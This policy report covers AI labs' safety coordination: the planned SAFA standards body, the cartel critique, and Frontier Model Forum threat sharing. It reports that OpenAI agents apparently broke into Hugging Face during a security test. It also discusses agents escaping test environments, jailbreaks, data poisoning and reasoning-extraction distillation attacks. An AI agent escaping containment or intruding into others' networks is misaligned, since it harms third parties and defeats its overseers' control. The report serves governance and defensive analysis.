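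Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for FINRA, but it doesn't depend on their goodwill, because US law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* notes that Hassabis left open whether an AI version should be a public-private partnership or an industry self-regulator.

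A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, added urgency, but it came to light after the proposal. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a security test, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had held several working-group meetings about a standards body. The first was in July, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks were under way before mid-September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing.

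The three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

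Both accounts may be right, since Zuckerberg and Huang had official access to the White House. *Trump Recruits Tech Titans for AI Advisory Council* lists them among the president's science and technology advisers. But it also lists Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, so Google had a connection there too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the leading labs would have to set up a standards body even without the government's support.

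The body they are planning, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would have four main jobs, as 李 describes it:

- support tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify what labs must do to meet the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify auditors, so that a lab cannot simply hire a lenient one.

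These functions would make SAFA more demanding than the Forum, but it would lack the legal support that makes FINRA effective. Stan reports that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers. Unless a government, an insurer or large customers required SAFA's approval, a lab that failed a test could leave SAFA and release the model anyway.

The working group has also not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Doing so would let SAFA learn directly what the models can do and compare labs on the same terms. It would also require expensive computing power and scarce experts, which the companies being graded would pay for. If SAFA only certified other testers, it would cost less but would rely on their capacity and their access to models.

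SAFA's relationship with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models, is just as unsettled. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want SAFA to supplement its testing. In June 2026, however, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that proposed strengthening CAISI (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The two positions are compatible if CAISI and SAFA divide the work, for example with CAISI running tests that need classified knowledge and SAFA running routine ones. Without such a division, labs would face two sets of tests for the same risks and could cite whichever result was more favourable.

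SAFA would also need to define a frontier model. A threshold based on training computation is easy to apply before a model exists, but it misses capable models trained with little computing power. A threshold based on capability targets the danger more directly, but models have to be tested to see whether they meet it. SAFA could run a cheap screening test on many models and fully evaluate those that score high. According to 李, SAFA would develop standards and benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation. The working group expects to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, although they could come under the rules later if their models became capable enough.

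The reported candidates for senior posts show how small the pool of qualified people is. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden White House. Paul Christiano is a reported candidate for scientific adviser. He has rare expertise, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which ties him to one of the labs under review, and advises CAISI, the government centre whose work SAFA might duplicate. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list, and some candidates may no longer be under consideration.

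According to major news reports, SAFA was still only a plan in early December 2026. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but this is unconfirmed. The companies' leaders were still asking for outside rules. Grande (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both renewed their calls for tighter guardrails on 30 November. According to The National, Hassabis, who has given up running Google's AI work and plans to spend more time on policy, still wants international standards. 李 reports a more sceptical view from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

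### Companies that use AI organise separately

Deployers have no seat of their own in the Forum and no announced role in SAFA. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council to get a larger say in AI policy. Their open letter complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

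John Bailey, an adviser to the council, described two practical problems for businesses that use AI companies' models. AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to these businesses, even though the businesses must deal with the consequences. The businesses also worry that a lab could abruptly shut down a model after a safety incident, as if with a "kill switch", and disable critical systems built around it.

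The second worry conflicts with the Paris call's promise to shut systems down when things go wrong. Suppose an airline uses a model to schedule maintenance, and the lab finds that criminals can use the same model to break into computer networks. Switching the model off is the cautious choice for the lab, but the airline may then have to ground aircraft or have tired staff do the scheduling by hand. A coalition of labs and deployers could agree in advance on a restricted mode, a notice period for less urgent cases, and a fallback that deployers test regularly. A coalition of labs alone has less reason to plan these measures, because its members aren't the ones whose work is interrupted.

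The Deployer Council is mainly a lobby. It also hopes to persuade a sceptical public of AI's benefits, which has little to do with reducing risk. The older AI Integrators Council has a similar purpose. Alteryx, Atlassian, Box, Docusign, Peraton, SAIC, Salesforce and Twilio formed it in June 2025 to represent companies that build AI into their own software. It wants policymakers to recognise that companies in the AI business have different roles and responsibilities (AI Integrators Council, 2025). This matters for safety if, for instance, a law requires the seller of a product to document how its model was trained. A firm that bought the model from a lab cannot do this, so requiring it to would protect nobody. Axios' *AI Integrators Council launches* (2025) quotes the council's director calling for a more nuanced view of the industry, which could equally lead to clearer duties or to fewer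 of them.

Dimon's alliance comes closer to an AI safety coalition. JPMorgan founded it with Mastercard, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others, and its members plan to develop a shared understanding of how they use AI, what could go wrong and which safeguards they need. A bank and a water company hardly compete, so they have few commercial secrets to protect from each other. An attack on one can also stop the other from working. The alliance aimed to have its expanded operation running by the end of 2026 but had published no results by August.

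Singapore's Future of Finance Institute does the same for a single industry. It has separate programmes to spread practical knowledge about AI among financial firms, develop guidance and common tools for AI agents, and promote good risk management. Because its members use AI for similar work, they can compare specific failures, such as an agent sending a payment to the wrong account. Deployers need to know how often a model fails in ordinary use, how much warning they will get, and who pays for the damage, while labs mostly study what a model could do in the worst case.

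### The charge of a cartel

The most pointed criticism of the planned standards body came from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. On 13 September 2026 he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, in remarks quoted by The Straits Times, complained about who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect.

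Cohere's later conduct fits that distinction. In November it signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, accepting some independent testing and common technical standards. Unlike SAFA, the Paris call also included governments and smaller AI companies. Cohere still has a commercial interest in the outcome, as does Canada, which also signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Canada had announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company.

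In a 1983 paper, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how such exclusion could be profitable, through a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A dominant firm can profit from a measure that increases its own costs if the measure harms its competitors more. Unlike a price war, the strategy doesn't require the firm to sell at a loss and hope to recover the money later. Safety rules could serve this purpose because large and small firms often pay about the same for an audit.

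Suppose that three labs and one small developer sell similar models. The small developer makes a profit of $15 million a year, and its low prices force the labs to keep theirs down. A new rule then requires each company to pay for a $20 million audit every year. The small developer would lose $5 million a year, so it closes. Its customers move to the labs, which can now charge more. Each lab's yearly profit rises by $30 million before it pays for the audit, so each comes out $10 million ahead, even if the audit prevents no harm.

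If the fee depended on revenue, the small developer might pay $2 million and stay in business. Each lab would still pay $20 million but gain nothing from a competitor's exit. A lab that supported this version would have to value the safety, or the public trust that comes with it, at $20 million or more. A company's choice between two versions of a rule can therefore reveal much more about its motives than its statements do.

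The theory shows that exclusion could be profitable, but it is harder to show that it is happening. The newsletter AI Central argues that it is, and calls the labs' safety campaign regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. It says the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to controls they already had, and that those controls could later become law for competitors, which would have to build them from scratch. It adds that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has described the safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors through compliance costs.

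Part of this argument has support elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* also found that the accord's commitments went little further than existing practice, and the accord's text allows for turning them into law. But AI Central is an unsigned newsletter and doesn't estimate what compliance would cost a small developer. Without an estimate, it is unclear whether the cost would force companies out of the market or only inconvenience them.

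Meta doesn't fit a simple split between large and small firms. It could easily afford the audits, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the accord, yet Zuckerberg opposed a new regulator, so cost is unlikely to be his reason. Meta may object more to rivals having a say in when it can launch a model. Nvidia also signed the accord, but Huang has called warnings that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so rules that slowed development or left fewer developers could reduce its sales. These commercial interests don't prove either company's argument wrong, and the same is true of SAFA's founders.

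Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint. They publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download and run it. Afterwards they cannot monitor how people use it, repair every copy or switch it off. A standard that required all three would suit companies that run models on their own servers but would in effect ban open weights. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could make it hard for these developers to take part in setting standards. But publishing the weights can also create a real danger, because users can remove the safeguards and no one can recall the model. If a standard exempted these models altogether, attackers could easily use them instead.

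Chinese labs belong to neither the Forum nor the group planning SAFA. Their absence limits any agreement on restraint, because members would fear falling behind companies that are not bound by it. It matters less for an agreement on how to test models or report incidents, which can help members even if no outsider adopts it. Inviting Chinese labs would be politically difficult. Amodei, whose company is one of SAFA's founders, supports stricter controls on China's access to advanced chips, and a Chinese lab would have little reason to trust him as a partner or to send its test results to an American body. Governments may have to reach an agreement first, and companies could then exchange a narrow set of warnings under it.

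The founders can partly answer the charge that their coalition is a cartel. They sought government oversight first and went ahead by themselves only when it stalled, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to escape supervision. But seeking oversight doesn't clear them entirely, since companies can also capture a government regulator. Hassabis's argument for industry funding is also plausible: a tester needs expensive experts and computing power. He concedes part of Gomez's point, though, when he says that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone".

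If the plan's first evaluations apply only to the most advanced labs, the founders will bear the cost and smaller developers will pay nothing. But those developers may later have to meet standards they had no part in writing. By then the founders will have adapted their tools and staff to the standards, and any change will cost them money. A company such as Cohere could therefore gain more from joining early to help write the standards than from being exempt at first.

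### Telling a safety rule from an entry barrier

The same rule can both reduce danger and keep out competitors, so the useful question is whether another version would give the same protection while excluding fewer firms. The table applies this question to the main choices a standards body must make.

| Choice | More likely to protect incumbents | More likely to target the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any developer the founders call "frontier" | Any developer whose model passes a published danger threshold |
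| Who pays | Every developer pays the same fee | Fees rise with revenue, and small firms can use shared test facilities |
| What developers must do | Copy the founders' committees and procedures | Show a required result by any reliable method |
| Who votes | Founders hold a permanent majority | Independent experts, deployers and smaller developers share control |
| How disputes end | The body rejects a model without giving reasons | An independent panel hears appeals by a fixed deadline |
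| How long a rule lasts | Until the founders agree to change it | Until a set date, unless a review finds it still works |

Some of these features have drawbacks. If the body published its tests in full, developers could train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer, so it might publish the method and keep the exact questions secret. A required result can also be harder to check than a required procedure. Each additional group with a vote can slow down decisions, which is dangerous when a new kind of attack is spreading.

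Another option is for a regulator, rather than companies, to write the standards. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a regulator that would set minimum standards after considering industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. The regulator could intervene against an imminent threat that existing standards did not cover, but a court would promptly review its decision. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Having a regulator write the standards would prevent three labs from writing rules for everyone else, but the regulator would need enough expertise to avoid simply copying what the labs told it.

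Established standards organisations offer broader representation, although they may be too slow. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 standards experts about how far international standards can help govern advanced AI. The experts praised these organisations' reputation and international membership but saw difficulties with fast-moving technology and questions of value. Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the organisations should handle well-understood issues and work with more specialised bodies on the newest ones. SAFA could become one of those specialised bodies if it passed its mature standards on to a wider organisation, where Cohere, open-weight developers and Chinese labs would have a better chance of being heard.

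A government could also authorise several private standards bodies and let developers choose among them. A developer that found one body biased towards its founders could go to another, so no group of incumbents would control the only route to market. However, the bodies might compete for customers by making their tests easier. The government would have to watch for this and withdraw authorisation from any body whose approved models repeatedly turned out to be unsafe.

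## Sharing information about threats and weaknesses

Information sharing is the most developed form of cooperation among the labs. A lab can warn a rival about an attack without delaying a product or accepting anyone's rules. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement, which all six Forum members signed.

### The agreement of March 2025

When the Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement, it reported that technical experts and lawyers from the member firms had spent about a year working out what the companies could exchange and which legal protections they needed. In the meantime, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected, the Forum notified researchers doing similar work at the other firms. This was easier because the briefings drew on published work, so no firm had to reveal confidential information.

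The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that make a model less safe or secure. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A firm might share who the attackers seem to be, how they got in, or the technical traces they left.
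- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Some of this information is much easier to share than the rest. Reporting a threat means describing an outsider's behaviour, while reporting a vulnerability usually means admitting a fault in one's own product. A report on a capability may reveal to competitors how far an unreleased model has come, which could make the race less safe, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

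The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. A firm may not use a rival's warning to build a better product, but it may use it to improve its filters, design tests, look for the same weakness in its own systems or generate training examples that close a known safety gap.

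### From one firm's discovery to another's repair

The Forum has not published a step-by-step procedure, but its documents allow a partial reconstruction. Suppose an engineer at one lab finds a jailbreak that gets the lab's model to help with a cyberattack. The lab has to decide whether the problem fits one of the three categories. This jailbreak does, but a chatbot misquoting a price would not. Sharing is voluntary, so the lab then has to decide whether to send the information. Its lawyers would probably want to remove customers' data and anything that a competition authority could read as commercial planning.

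The jailbreak then goes through the Forum's legal and technical system, built to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The receiving firm passes it to the people who build its defences. They can try it on their own model, repair the model if it works, and add the jailbreak to the tests that later models must pass.

It is unclear from the public record whether the Forum's staff examine each item or only maintain the channel, how quickly a warning must be passed on, and whether a recipient has to tell the sender if the warning was useful. The limits on use are also hard to enforce. An engineer who has learned how a rival's filter works cannot forget it when designing a commercial feature, and the rival would have trouble proving that the idea came from a warning.

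### What the Forum publishes about results

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information and used it to make their models safer. They had also used it to create new guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Every lab has to decide which of these requests its models should answer, and comparing difficult cases can help all of them.

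The May brief mostly explains how three activities differ. Suppose a lab's AI agents escape from a test environment and enter another company's network. *Incident response* means stopping the agents and repairing the damage. *Incident reporting* means formally notifying an authority, usually because a law requires it. *Information sharing* means telling other labs how the agents got out, so that those labs can check their own test environments. It can also cover near misses, such as a failed escape attempt, which may fall below the threshold for a formal report.

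The Frontier Model Forum shares information but is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026. The brief argues that firms will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. That is plausible, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would have to do the reporting. A law could address the concern by tying the duty to the incident itself, so that a lab would have to report a break-in whether or not it had told its rivals.

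According to the brief, sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Frontier Model Forum doesn't say what these improvements were, and it publishes no count of the items exchanged, no response times and no measured effects. Its page on the programme lists only the announcement, the February update and the May brief.

Without published figures on the Forum's information sharing, outsiders cannot tell how much its members share or whether all six firms contribute. Even an accurate report that a firm repaired a flaw after a warning does not show whether the firm already knew about the flaw. Four numbers would help a great deal: how many members shared information, how long warnings took to arrive, how long repairs took, and how often a warning revealed a flaw the recipient had missed. The Forum could publish these as yearly aggregates without describing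 any attack.

The lack of figures also makes it hard to judge the planned pilot with non-members. In May the Forum was still working on this expansion and exploring what it could share with governments. If most useful warnings come from two or three firms, adding a firm that mainly receives warnings would protect another model but might annoy the firms that supply them.

### Lantern and the cybersecurity centres

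Lantern shows that a confidential exchange can publish figures. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies working against online child sexual exploitation, launched it in 2023 after a two-year pilot. A company that finds abuse on its platform uploads a "signal", such as a web address, a keyword, account details, or a hash (a digital fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing what it shows). Other companies can search their own platforms for matches and decide for themselves what to do.

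According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled in Lantern, and participants shared 983,602 signals that year. About 58% were web addresses and 38% were hashes. The table combines the 2025 results with those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and the running totals in its *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025*.

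| Action after a Lantern signal | 2024 | 2025 | Since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 | 164,575 |
| Web addresses acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 | 163,112 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 | Not given |

Actions against accounts fell by 69% in 2025, although the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* states that the number of companies meeting its standard for engagement nearly doubled. The new signals may have been less useful, offenders may have moved elsewhere, or companies may have counted differently. The totals don't show what caused the fall or how many children the programme protected. But they let outsiders notice the fall and ask about it, which nobody can do with the Forum.

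The 2024 figures also leave out what the uploading company did on its own platform, so they come closer to measuring what sharing added. The Forum could do the same by counting only repairs at firms that had not found the flaw themselves.

Lantern also names companies that have enrolled but do not yet contribute regularly. Its 2025 report lists eight, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom. Some may have been new, but a company that appears on the list year after year will be expected to explain why.

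The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to assess Lantern's risks to users' rights. The assessment did not measure whether Lantern reduces abuse. One risk BSR found is that signals could lose their context as they move between platforms, so several companies could act on the same mistake and shut an innocent person out of all their services. BSR recommended checks on the quality of signals and suggested looking into outside audits and access for trusted researchers once the programme had matured.

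When labs exchange account details, one lab's mistake can spread to the others. A security researcher who tests models for jailbreaks can look like an attacker. If one lab bans the researcher and the others copy the ban, the researcher loses access to most of the leading models at once, and the labs lose someone who was finding flaws in their models. A lab should check a rival's report against its own records before it closes an account, and users should have a way to appeal.

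Cybersecurity has a longer record of sharing information about threats. After a presidential directive in 1998, American industries began to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), one for each sector. The financial sector's ISAC opened in 1999. A bank that finds malicious software on its network can send its ISAC the address of the server that the software contacts. The ISAC can remove the bank's name and pass the address on to other banks, which can block it without learning who was attacked.

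A related US government service exchanges such data automatically. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators shared through it had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. Hundreds of organisations had taken part in the service, but officials attributed much of the fall to a single federal agency that had stopped contributing. The Forum has six members, so it may depend even more on one or two of them.

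AI flaws are also harder to pass on than a server address. A bank can block an address in minutes, but a lab may have to retrain a model to stop a jailbreak, and the new version may fail in some other way. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) tries to allow for this. More than 120 organisations in Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance published the proposal in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE could turn them into tests and detection rules that anyone can reuse. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent's failed attempts to get past a boundary never make the news. SAFE would also cover open models, which the Forum's channel doesn't reach directly.

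### Copied models and shared interests

The exchange that has attracted the most attention concerns adversarial distillation, which means copying a rival's model by training on its outputs. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three labs were using the Forum to help one another detect it. A longer version of the story, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, reported that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

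Sharing information helps labs detect copying because copiers spread their requests over many accounts and providers. A payment card used to open 20 accounts at one lab may look unremarkable until two other labs report that the same card did so there that week. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of spreading out their operations this way to avoid detection (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies urged model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see.

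One campaign against OpenAI illustrates how companies share information about threats and how little of that sharing is public. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI noticed a few suspicious requests on 1 July 2026, then 16,000 from about 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The requests were attempts to extract the model's protected reasoning, the working it does before it answers, which is valuable training material. By 28 July, when OpenAI reported having stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence for the link. It also said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had informed the Forum.

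Neither Johnson nor Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the date of that warning. The other labs may have received it in July, while the campaign was under way, or only around 30 September, when OpenAI made the case public. They may not have needed it, because independent researchers had tested related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported them. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks.

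Whether this work serves safety or revenue depends partly on what the copiers want. The safety argument depends on copying passing on dangerous skills, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal experiment that tested this. Researchers trained copies of the same starting model on material from a stronger one. Some were trained only on what users normally see, including answers and summaries of the reasoning, while others were also trained on the exact reasoning. The models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. This supports protecting the reasoning in particular, but it doesn't show that any copied model has caused harm, and OpenAI also profits from preventing copies.

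The commercial motive is at least as well documented. Hindustan Times cites an unnamed source who said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year. The skills that NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of copying include legal work, creative writing, answering questions and coaching. The public does not need a security alliance to protect it from a cheaper model that can coach writers. The agencies' lists for other companies include software engineering, which has more obvious uses in cyberattacks, but also customer service dialogue.

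*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models. Martindale also notes that copiers can buy conversations with a model from third parties, which is harder to stop. Comparing suspicious accounts would do little to prevent this.

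The exchange probably serves both purposes. The Forum's limits on use can't separate them, because closing a copier's account counts as threat detection whatever the motive. The case that the exchange serves safety would be stronger if the labs prioritized campaigns that target dangerous skills and tested whether suspected copies refuse harmful requests.

Distillation is also an unusually easy subject for rivals to cooperate on. All three labs lose money to the same outsiders, and reporting an outsider's misconduct embarrasses none of them. Any success here is therefore weak evidence that they would tell one another about their own failed safety tests or accidents.

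### Why firms hold back

A warning creates a record of what a firm knew and when. If a lab tells its rivals about a jailbreak in March, repairs its own model in May, and then learns that a criminal used the jailbreak in April, the victim's lawyers could use the March message as evidence against the lab. Legal protection for sharing in good faith can make firms less afraid to send warnings, but it should not excuse the two-month delay. Recipients may also worry about legal consequences. BSR warned that legal pressure on Lantern's members to act on every signal could discourage them from taking part fully, or lead them to act automatically without checking. Recipients need to be able to examine a warning, reject it for a good reason and record that reason.

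Legal protection does not protect a firm's reputation, because the firm can still look careless. Anonymous submission helps in a large group, but in the Forum a recipient knows that a warning came from one of five other firms. Even a blind guess is right 20% of the time, and the model's writing style may reveal the sender. An intermediary could make the sender harder to identify by rewriting reports and releasing several at once, although delaying an urgent warning until others arrive would defeat its purpose. Admitting more firms would also make anonymity work better.

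Firms also fear giving away trade secrets. They can often avoid this by sharing an attack but not their defence against it. If the attack itself reveals too much, a trusted intermediary could run it against every member's model and tell each firm only how its own model did. The intermediary would need technical staff and access to the models, and it would attract spies. Some firms may also distrust an intermediary that depends on their largest rivals for its budget.

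Some shared information is itself dangerous. A collection of working jailbreaks helps defenders, but attackers could use it too, and every additional recipient is another place it could leak from. If each firm has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six firms and 45% with 30. This growing risk is the main argument for caution about the pilot with non-members.

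Cybersecurity teams manage the danger by labelling each item with how widely it may be shared. The agencies' advisory on distillation carries the most open label, which allows anyone to pass it on, while the strictest label limits an item to its original recipients. Labs could similarly send a working jailbreak only to firms whose models it affects, and give everyone else a general description once the weakness is fixed.

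Governments are harder to fit into such a scheme. They hold intelligence about attackers that no lab has, and *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion center to combine the two sides' knowledge. But firms may share less if regulators can see it. According to BSR, Lantern's members agree not to accept signals directly from governments and must disclose any government request for access within 14 days. Those rules suit a programme that handles private users' data, but a lab that has found signs of a biological attack would need to reach the authorities much faster. An AI exchange therefore needs an emergency route for a short list of cases.

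To deter free riding, a coalition needs a reciprocity rule under which members must contribute reports to keep receiving them. Giving credit when another member confirms that a report revealed a real flaw would work better than requiring a minimum number of reports, which would fill the channel with trivial ones. The Forum's brief already warns about low-value noise. The credit could depend on the flaw's severity, perhaps measured on the Forum's draft scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale gives most weight to how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools offer.

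But if the Forum punished a member that never contributed by withholding warnings, that member's model would become easier to attack, and the public would bear some of the harm. A member may also have little to report because its model is attacked less often or its security team is small. The Forum could instead send urgent warnings to all members and reserve other benefits, such as test datasets and access to other firms' specialists, for those that contribute. A firm that shared nothing could still protect its users, but it would have to do more of the work itself.

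## Coalitions formed for a single problem

The Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year working out what they could tell one another. Companies facing a sudden threat don't have that long, so they have to start before they have settled the terms, sometimes with people they have never met, and later decide when to stop. Four examples are a group that fought a computer worm in 2009, a pledge about the elections of 2024, an exchange of safety tests between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and a project that Anthropic started in 2026 to find and repair software flaws.

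### Trust without a shared history

Trust between companies usually builds slowly, as each sees the other keep its word. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and Kramer, 1996) argues that members of temporary groups have no such history and must decide at once whether to trust one another. They rely mostly on information from outside the group, such as a person's job, training or employer, and the paper calls the result "swift trust". For example, a camera operator on a film crew may never have met the electrician, but assumes that anyone hired as an electrician can wire a lamp safely.

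TheorizeIt (2019), a reference site for theories used in information systems research, lists three conditions for it. The group has a limited life, its members share a fairly clear goal, and they can succeed only by coordinating their work closely. A limited life might help by capping how long anyone is exposed to a bad partner, a clear goal by letting members judge whether a colleague is helping, and close coordination by soon revealing anyone who isn't.

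Swift trust also breaks easily. A member who knows only a colleague's job title has little reason to forgive that colleague's first mistake. *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, a set of case studies of project teams that worked across countries and only by computer, found signs of swift trust but called it "very fragile and temporal". *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* treats swift trust as different in kind and origin from the trust that people build by dealing with one another. If so, a group can't assume that swift trust will grow into that kind of trust.

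The theory is about trust between people and doesn't account for the approvals companies require. An engineer at one lab may trust an engineer at another within an hour, but neither can hand over a model or a customer's data until an executive or a lawyer agrees.

### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited. The infected computers formed a botnet, a network that the worm's author could command remotely. Each day they generated a list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The author needed to register only one of these domains, so anyone who wanted to cut the author off had to block all 250 every day.

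By late December the worm had infected at least a million computers, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security. Some researchers were buying the domains one by one with their own money. On 28 January 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets, set up a mailing list. On 3 and 4 February several of the main figures met in Atlanta, at a conference others had organised on threats to the domain name system. Microsoft announced the working group on 12 February.

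The group eventually listed 30 members, including Microsoft and rival antivirus companies such as Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky. The members also included the registries Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, which together ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, also took part.

The group could move in two weeks because most of its core members had known one another for years from earlier fights against malicious software, so swift trust doesn't explain the quick start. One core member guessed that 80–90% of the names would also appear on the lists of other such efforts.

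Analysts reverse-engineered the worm and reproduced the formula that generated its domain names. Other members used the formula to compile daily lists of names, checked whether any belonged to a real business, and sent the lists to the registries. The registries then directed the domains to "sinkholes", servers that record which infected computers connect to them. A security firm could use these records to sell clean-up services, so the group kept them at Georgia Tech, a university that all the rivals could accept. ICANN waived its registration fees, which it had never been asked to do before.

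The author responded in late February with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread over the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the operators of those domains, many of whom had never dealt with it. It relied on something like swift trust. The operators had a briefing pack, a narrow request, and the word of ICANN, whose role they all knew. One accused ICANN of threatening it and a few replied that their own country's rules were an obstacle, but the vast majority cooperated, and nearly all agreed to continue blocking the names until the end of 2009.

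The group's growth strained trust among its original members. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's author was one of them. The group split into six subgroups for management, analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data, clean-up and public relations, with about a dozen people making the main decisions by consensus. The smaller lists allowed a new round of vetting but left some leaders unable to see what the whole group was doing. Members also quarrelled over publicity, because those who had agreed not to talk to reporters saw others doing so and suspected them of taking credit for everyone's work.

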